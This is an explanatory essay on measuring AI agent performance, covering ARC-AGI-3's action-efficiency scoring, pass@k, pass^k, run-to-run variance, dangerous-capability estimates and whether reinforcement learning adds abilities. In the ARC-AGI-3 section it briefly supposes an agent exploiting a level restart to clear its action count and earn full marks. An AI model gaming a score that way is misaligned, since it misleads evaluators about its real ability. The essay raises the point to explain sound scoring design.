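ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures how well a player learns by trial and error, whereas in a household task searching is a means of reaching an object such as a mug. The games come with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the aim by acting. Forbidding trial and error would make the games impossible, so the scoring takes every trial into account instead.

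ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) distinguishes exploration actions, which reveal how a game works, from execution actions, which apply a strategy, and counts both. The preview also showed why counting completed levels isn't enough, since random search could solve some of the early games. The winning program completed 18 levels with 255,964 actions and scored 12.58 per cent. Another program completed 13 levels with 109,108 actions and scored 6.71 per cent, while one that completed only five levels, with 11,890 actions, scored 8.04 per cent.

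For the full benchmark, ARC Prize compares the number of actions the agent takes on a level, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*. Its published examples fit this formula:

$$\text{level score}=\min\left(1.15,\;\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

If the baseline is ten actions, an agent that takes ten scores 100 per cent, one that takes 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Because the ratio is squared, wasted actions lower the score quickly. If an agent fails nine attempts and succeeds on the tenth, taking ten actions each time, pass@10 would count the task as solved, while this formula gives 1 per cent.

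The score for a whole game is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Consider a game with three levels and baselines of 10, 10 and 30 actions. An agent that takes 10, 20 and 20 actions has level scores of 1, 0.25 and 1.15, since the last is capped. Its score for the game is

$$\frac{1\times1+2\times0.25+3\times1.15}{1+2+3}=82.5\%$$

If it never completes the third level, it scores 25 per cent, and it couldn't score more than 50 per cent however efficiently it played the first two.

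ARC Prize counts every command that changes the state of the game as an action. It doesn't count reasoning, tool calls or retries that leave the game unchanged. The scoring rules don't mention restarting a level, but a restart changes the state of the game, so it should count as an action, and the actions before it should still count. If restarting cleared the count, an agent could explore for 500 actions, restart, and finish in ten for full marks.

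Human players face a similar restriction. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 458 members of the public had a single attempt at each game they played. A second attempt would have measured memory as well as learning. During the benchmark's preview, people who kept practising eventually found the shortest possible route through a game.

The baseline was originally the second-best player's action count on each level, but this made scores depend too much on luck. In at least one level, nobody could work out the best route from the start, and an unlucky early choice made the lowest count impossible to match. The mug room has the same problem. If the second-best player finds the mug in the second drawer, someone who searches just as sensibly but finds it in the sixth scores only 11 per cent, counting each drawer as one action. ARC Prize therefore switched to the median player,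 and raised the cap on each level's score from 100 to 115 per cent so that one poor level wouldn't ruin the score for an otherwise excellent game.

The median covers only the people who completed the level. When their number is even, the organisers take the slower of the two in the middle, so if only two people complete a level, the baseline is the slower of them. In one of the public games, only two of 14 players reached the end, so matching the baseline on its last level would be far better than typical.

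### More attempts or longer ones?

ARC-AGI-3 counts all of an agent's exploration in one total. Zhai and colleagues, in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, instead use PASS@(*k*,*T*), which sets separate limits on the number of runs, *k*, and the rounds of interaction in each run, *T*. They draw a new set of runs for each value of *T* and apply the usual counting formula for pass@k.

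The experiment tested a model with seven billion parameters on HotPotQA questions. In each round, the model could search a collection of ten paragraphs. Some questions require two linked facts. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model would normally look up the film to learn the director's name, then look up the director. The table shows the percentage of 100 such questions that the model answered correctly before any further training.

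| Rounds allowed | One run | At least one of 64 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 3 |
| 1 | 30.7 | 67 |
| 2 | 34.1 | 76 |
| 3 | 35.9 | 76 |
| 5 | 36.3 | 77 |

One round of searching achieved far more than 64 guesses without searching. After two rounds, further searching added little, and extra runs became the main source of improvement. Someone who runs the agent once still benefits from the rise from 1.1 to 36.3 per cent that came from searching. But to benefit from the further rise to 77 per cent that came from extra runs, that person would have to recognise the right answer among 64 runs, and the experiment used the answer key to do this.

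Zhai and colleagues argue that resampling with a single search can never answer a linked question, because the second search depends on the result of the first. Their own figures contradict this, since the model answered 67 of the 100 questions at least once with one search. It may sometimes have guessed the missing fact or found the second paragraph directly, which isn't so unlikely when there are only ten paragraphs.

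They also offer a proof that a higher limit can never lower the score, since an agent can leave the extra rounds unused. But on questions that compare two things, the agent's success in a single run fell from 31.6 per cent with two rounds to 18.6 per cent with five. The proof would hold if the agent behaved the same way under both limits, but the limit seems to have changed what it did.

The study mainly examined what agents gain from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful runs. With 64 runs of up to five rounds, the trained agent answered 81 of the linked questions, compared with 77 for the original. It answered five that the original missed and missed one that the original answered. Its success rate in a single run was slightly lower than the original's, at 33.5 per cent. The researchers conclude that training enlarged the set of problems the agent could solve.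 Those six questions are weak evidence for that, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 22 per cent of the time if each question were equally likely to favour either agent.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) followed up in November with more tasks and up to 128 runs per problem. The trained models stayed ahead as the number of runs grew, which supports the earlier conclusion, but their advantage depended on having enough turns. The next table shows results for a four-billion-parameter model, where a problem counts as solved if any of eight runs succeeded.

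| Task | Full limit (turns) | Original, quarter limit (%) | Trained, quarter limit (%) | Original, full limit (%) | Trained, full limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a grid (FrozenLake) | 70 | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
| Writing programs (DeepCoder-MT) | 10 | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
| Using software tools (BFCL) | 24 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| Querying databases (InterCode-SQL) | 10 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |

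Training helped on every task when the full number of turns was allowed, but on none when only a quarter of them were. A very low limit makes some problems impossible for any agent, but Zhu and colleagues calculated how many remained solvable and found that both models had plenty of room to improve.

To find the reason, the researchers placed both models in identical situations and compared their next actions. The trained model chose the better action in only 42.8 per cent of the grid situations and 46.8 per cent of the programming ones. When the researchers introduced a mistake beforehand, the figures rose to 65.7 and 67.3 per cent. Training had made the model better at recovering from errors but not at avoiding them. Recovery is a real skill, but it requires spare turns and is little use after an agent has sent a payment or deleted a database.

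The programming task also shows that a limit on turns can hide repeated attempts. In each turn, the agent can submit a program, see how it did on unit tests and revise it. If those tests also decide the score, a run of ten turns contains up to ten graded attempts, and eight runs contain up to 80, but the result would still be reported as eight attempts. As with pass@k, whether the trial and error is legitimate depends on who would have the tests.

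Zhu and colleagues made agents less dependent on spare turns by varying the turn limit at random during training and telling the model how many turns it had left. An agent trained this way can't rely on having time to fix a careless first move. Averaged over four tasks, two model sizes and three training methods, this training raised success by about 7.5 points at a quarter of the full limit and by 1.3 points at the full limit.

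## Should a report give pass@1, pass@k or success on every attempt?

Zhu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of an agent's eight runs succeeded. That made sense for studying what training adds to a model. But a traveller who asks an agent to change a flight needs the first attempt to work, and an airline that gives an agent thousands of similar requests needs it to work almost every time. An agent can therefore score very well on the researchers' measure, succeed only moderately often on the first attempt, and be too unreliable for the airline to use.

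### One attempt per task, many runs of the test

A single-attempt rule limits the agent, but the evaluator can still repeat the whole test. Suppose an evaluator runs a mug planner ten times, resets the room each time and passes no information from one run to the next. If three runs succeed, the average success rate is 30 per cent. This average includes every run, not just the best one, so it still measures how often a single attempt works. Pass@10 would count the same task as solved because at least one of the ten runs succeeded.

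In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary from run to run. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. An agent edits the code to fix each problem, and automatic tests check the result. They combined three models, two scaffolds (the software that lets a model run commands and edit files) and two temperature settings, then ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total.

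The best and worst runs of the same model and scaffold differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 per cent of the problems on average with the simpler scaffold, but individual runs ranged from 28.8 to 32.4 per cent, so a team that ran it only once could have published either extreme.

Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the scores repeatable. With the second scaffold, scores for another model, Qwen3-32B, still ranged from 19.8 to 25.2 per cent. In one pair of its runs at temperature zero, the text matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and inserted its new code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and fixed the problem. Temperature zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average from 31.4 to 20.4 per cent, so a team that chose it for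 repeatability would have underrated the model.

The remedy is to average several runs. The typical standard deviation of a single run was 1.5 points, and averaging ten runs reduces it to about 0.5. Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs of each agent a fair comparison needs. Their figures match the usual formula for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5 per cent significance level, where σ is the standard deviation of one run:

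$$n\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, detecting a two-point improvement takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one run of a software benchmark can cost a few hundred dollars with a leading model. At $300 a run, 36 runs would cost $10,800 per agent, which explains why so many published scores come from one run.

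Publishing the best of several runs is worse than publishing a single one. If run-to-run errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten runs will be about 2.3 points above the average, which is similar to the improvements many papers report.

### Success on all k attempts

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) wanted a measure suited to customer service. In their benchmark, *τ-bench*, agents handle requests for a simulated shop and a simulated airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow the company's written policy when it changes orders or bookings. A program then checks whether the company's database is in the one correct final state and whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information.

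They defined pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", as the probability that all *k* independent attempts at a task succeed. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, this is *p*^*k*. To estimate it from *n* attempts with *c* successes, they calculate the share of groups of *k* attempts that contain no failures:

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^{\wedge}k}=\binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

If seven of ten attempts succeed, 21 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 8.3 per cent. Raising the observed success rate of 0.7 to the fifth power would give 16.8 per cent. On average, this shortcut gives too high an estimate of pass^5, while the similar shortcut for pass@k gives too low an estimate.

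Suppose the true success rate is 70 per cent. The chance that at least one of five attempts works is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8 per cent, and the chance that all five work is 0.7⁵, or 16.8 per cent. A benchmark with two tasks, one that always works and one that works 40 per cent of the time, has the same average success rate but very different results over five attempts.

| Tasks | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@5 (%) | Pass^5 (%) |
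|---|---|---|---|
| One task with a 70% success rate | 70 | 99.8 | 16.8 |
| Two tasks, with success rates of 100% and 40% | 70 | 96.1 | 50.5 |

The second benchmark's pass^5 is three times as high because its first task never fails. Its second task almost never succeeds five times in a row. A company that could give the agent only requests like the first task would have a completely reliable system, but the average of 70 per cent would not show this.

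Real results look more like the second row. GPT-4o, the best model Yao and colleagues tested, succeeded on 61.2 per cent of attempts at the shop tasks, but it succeeded on all eight attempts (pass^8) for fewer than 25 per cent of the tasks. Today's models are much stronger, but the pattern is still useful. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been only 2 per cent, so GPT-4o must have been very reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

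Bjarnason and colleagues found the same unevenness in software repair. Devstral-2, their strongest model, had a pass@1 of 63.5 per cent, a pass@5 of 76.2 and a pass^5 of 49.1. If all the tasks had been equally hard, its pass@5 would have been 99.4 per cent and its pass^5 10.3. DeepSWE-preview depended more on luck, with a pass@1 of 34.4 per cent, a pass@5 of 52.9 and a pass^5 of 15.5.

Yao and colleagues left out agents such as Reflexion, which reflect on a failure and try again, because they argued that a real agent has only one chance to serve a customer. Repeated attempts can't inflate pass^k, since it requires success on every attempt and each extra one can only lower the score.

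But a planner can be consistent without being skilled. Suppose there are ten rooms with ten numbered drawers each, and the mug is in a different drawer number in each room. Two planners get five attempts per room, and the mug doesn't move between attempts. One planner always opens drawer 1, and the other picks a drawer at random.

| Planner | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@5 (%) | Pass^5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
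| Always opens drawer 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Opens a random drawer | 10 | 41 | 0.001 |

The random planner scores higher on pass@5 and the stubborn one on pass^5, but they are equally good when given one attempt in an unfamiliar room, and only pass@1 reflects this. When hidden state matters, averaging over many rooms is better than repeating a few. In τ-bench, the simulated customer's wording varies between attempts, so pass^k there measures whether an agent can cope with different versions of the same request.

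### When one success is enough

Pass@k is the right measure for a developer with a good set of tests or a mathematician with a proof checker, for whom a pass@1 of 5 per cent may be enough.

It also matters in tests for dangerous capabilities, such as cyberattacks, because an attacker may be able to try many times. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, point out that even a low chance of success may be unacceptable on such tasks. Suppose a model succeeds once in 200 attempts on average. An evaluator who runs it 100 times has a 61 per cent chance of seeing no successes, but an attacker who runs it 1,000 times has a 99.3 per cent chance of at least one. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, 100 failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 3 per cent.

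Pass@k estimates the danger well if the attacker can recognise a success and can fail without consequences. Someone testing an attack on a private copy of a program can do both. On a live system, an early failure might alert the defenders, and pass@k would then overestimate the danger. An evaluator who wants an upper limit may accept this, since overestimating a danger is usually safer than missing it.

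An agent that rarely succeeds at a task may need many runs before it succeeds once, so evaluators have looked for shortcuts. Højmark and colleagues tested two from earlier work by Phuong and colleagues. One divides a task into milestones, starts the agent at each milestone in turn and multiplies the success rates. On ten tasks, this method consistently underestimated the success rate measured in 100 complete runs, and for seven tasks the difference was larger than the method's margin of error. Agents can reach a correct answer without passing every milestone, and the method doesn't count those routes.

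In the other shortcut, the model proposes several next steps, ranked by probability, and a human expert picks the first useful one. If the expert picks the *i*-th proposal, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). This factor is one half even when the expert accepts the first proposal, so for a five-step task that the model always gets right, the estimate would be 1/32, or about 3 per cent. Both shortcuts therefore make a model look less capable than it is, which is the dangerous kind of error.

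In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues fit a distribution of success rates across all the tasks in a benchmark, so that results on some tasks inform the estimates for others. This can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate pass@k for the whole benchmark. The method is less reassuring for a single especially dangerous task, because that task may not resemble the rest.

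### What a large k hides

For any task that a system can solve at all, pass@k approaches 100 per cent as *k* grows. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, illustrated this with a 20-sided die in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (January 2026). If the die "passes" only when it shows one particular number, it passes 5 per cent of the time but has a pass@100 of 99.4 per cent. Brooker argues that people who get one good result in ten tries will call the agent junk. He accepts pass@k for simple tasks with reliable automatic checks and no human waiting for the result.

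The problem is especially bad when there are few possible answers. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested models on probability questions whose answers took only 30 different values. Picking one of the 30 at random on each attempt would give a pass@100 of 97 per cent. With 8,192 attempts per question, an ordinary model reached 100 per cent.

They propose a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a proportion τ of a model's answers are correct. If *G*(τ) is that share, pass@k is a weighted average of it over all levels of reliability:

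$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau$$

At *k* = 1, pass@*k* gives every reliability threshold τ the same weight. At *k* = 100, about 95 per cent of the weight falls on thresholds below 3 per cent, so pass@100 depends almost entirely on whether a model ever succeeds. Cover@0.8 counts only problems the model gets right at least 80 per cent of the time. On five types of mathematics problem, an ordinary model's Cover@0.8 was 1.1 per cent, and the best of the specially trained versions reached 23.3 per cent.

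A smaller *k* reduces the effect of guessing. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values between 2 and 32. That range suits mathematics problems with many possible answers, but it still allows too many attempts for the room with ten drawers.

Pass@k also leaves out the cost of the extra attempts. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) compares elaborate coding agents with much simpler ways of trying again. The "retry" method calls GPT-4 up to five times at temperature zero, stopping when a program passes the example tests in the problem description. "Warming" does the same but raises the temperature in stages to 0.5. "Escalation" starts with a small, cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure. All three methods can generate several programs but submit only one for grading.

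The agents in the comparison were Reflexion, the tree-search method LATS, and LDB, which uses a model to debug the code. The table shows averages over five runs on the 164 HumanEval problems, at April 2024 prices.

| Method | Problems solved (%) | Total cost (US$) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one program | 89.6 | 1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0 | 2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2 | 2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0 | 0.27 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8 | 3.90 |
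| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3 | 6.36 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0 | 134.50 |

Warming matched the best agent at less than half the cost. LATS scored lower than warming and cost about 55 times as much. Reflexion did slightly worse than a single program from GPT-4, although its developers had reported a gain of 11 points on the same benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues used a later version of GPT-4, but Reflexion also did worse than GPT-4 alone when they repeated the test with a version from June 2023.

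These results show that a paper proposing a complicated agent should compare it with simple retries on the same budget. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the design or the extra calls helped. HumanEval is easy, though, and reflection or search may still help on harder tasks.

The same number of attempts can cost different amounts. On *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software design, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.447 out of 1 at its maximum effort setting and 0.274 at a lower setting that cost a tenth as much. A user could therefore buy ten attempts at the lower setting for the price of one at the maximum. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how well the user can pick the best of the ten.

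### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Pass@k has been most influential in a dispute about training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program grades several of the model's answers to each problem, usually raises pass@1. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this training also lets a model solve problems it previously could not.

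Yue and colleagues compared trained models with their base models (the versions before this training) on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, one base model was ahead by about nine points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell. They concluded that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of solutions it can find.

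They chose pass@k to explore the limits of a model's ability, not to measure its practical usefulness. They also checked whether the base models were just guessing. Among the hardest school mathematics problems that a base model had solved, 24 of 25 had at least one answer with correct reasoning. This is good evidence against guessing in this case, but they could check only a small share of the answers by hand.

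In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (2026), Chen Yang questioned how many of the published reversals were real. Estimates for neighbouring values of *k* reuse the same samples, so separate error bars can't establish that two curves cross. To count a reversal as real, Yang required the trained model to be clearly ahead at some smaller *k* and clearly behind at some larger one, using a single margin of error that covers the whole curve. Nine public models were tested at the usual limits on answer length. Only one met this standard, and it did so narrowly and failed after a correction for testing several models.

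The length limit affected the result because base models tend to write longer answers, and an unfinished answer counts as wrong. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space in 30.6 per cent of its answers, compared with 12.2 per cent for its trained version. The two curves didn't cross at that limit. They appeared to cross at 16,000 tokens, though the evidence was too weak to be sure, and they did cross at 32,000.

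On 1,060 new competition problems with the longer limit, Yang confirmed a reversal for two small models but found no good evidence of a loss for two larger ones. In a separate experiment with up to 4,096 attempts per problem, four versions of a small model, each trained by reinforcement learning, fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts. A version trained to imitate example solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

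The losses came from a small minority of problems. One base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. On problems like the second, the trained model usually kept giving the same wrong answer. Such a loss barely changes pass@1 if the original success rate was low. If the success rate on a problem falls from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, pass@1 drops by less than one percentage point, but pass@256 drops from 92 to 2.5 per cent.

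*What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) divides the gain in pass@1 from outcome RL into three parts. "Finishing" is the gain from completing more answers within the token limit, "reliability" is the gain from being right more often once finished, and "reach" is the gain from solving problems that the base model finished but got wrong in all eight attempts. To allow for luck, Yang subtracts from reach the base model's successes on problems that the trained model failed all eight times.

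Across 20 trained models, the average gains on a set of physics problems were 1.7 points from finishing, 2.6 from reliability and 0.3 from reach. The gain from reach was at most 2.1 points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, about five held up when Yang drew more samples or read the answers. Eight failed attempts are weak evidence that a problem is unsolvable, so this test should make new abilities look more common than they are. The small gain from reach therefore supports Yue and colleagues' conclusion.

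Common reinforcement learning methods reward each answer by how much better it is than the average of a group of answers to the same problem. If every answer is wrong, as can happen with problems at the edge of a model's ability, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from that problem. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) therefore used pass@256 to find problems that a model rarely or never solved. In each of three rounds, they gave the model a stronger model's solutions to 20 such problems before continuing with reinforcement learning.

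Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The training method is useful, but its results don't contradict Yue and colleagues, who had already found that learning from a stronger model's solutions raises the whole pass@k curve. Some of the new ability may have come from those solutions.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can create new abilities by improving the separate steps of a complex solution. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90 per cent, it will solve the problem 35 per cent of the time. This would almost certainly look like a new ability in a test with eight attempts, but it would look like an old ability that had become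 more reliable in a test with 10,000.

Part of the dispute is therefore about where to draw the line between "rarely" and "never", which pass@k can't settle. In practice, a user who gets one answer should prefer the model with the higher pass@1, which is usually the trained one. A developer who can check hundreds of answers automatically might do better with the base model, and should compare the two models at the number of attempts they plan to use.

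### What to disclose

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the procedure that produced it. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier review of 85 papers in software engineering. Eighteen used OpenAI models and published their materials. Only five of those had materials complete enough to run, and running them did not fully reproduce the original results for any of the five. Baltes and colleagues ask researchers to report model versions and settings, the software around the model, and logs of its sessions.

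A report on an evaluation with several samples or attempts needs a few more details. The table gives them for Kapoor and colleagues' retry method and Shinn and colleagues' household agent, which both try again after a failure.

| What to disclose | Retry method on HumanEval | Household agent in ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Samples drawn per task | Up to 5 programs | Up to 12 episodes |
| Graded attempts per task | 1 | Up to 12 |
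| What decides when to stop | Example tests in the task description | The environment's signal of success |
| Feedback to the model between attempts | None | The results of its actions and the failure of the trial |
| Resets | None needed | Same room after each failure |
| Memory between attempts | None | Its three most recent notes |
| Cost | $2.51 for 164 problems | Up to 360 actions per task |

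Both could report a single success rate above 90 per cent, but the table shows that only the retry method's score is for a system with one graded attempt.

A report should also name the scaffold and give the limits on time, tokens and actions. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, Devstral-2 solved 63.5 per cent of the problems with one scaffold and 34.9 per cent with the other, a far larger difference than any between runs. Researchers should state how many times they ran the whole test and how much the scores varied.

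If the attempts are independent, the most useful figures to publish are the numbers of successes and attempts for each task. With ten attempts per task, for example, readers can calculate pass@1, or pass@k and pass^k for any *k* up to ten, and choose the measure that fits their use.
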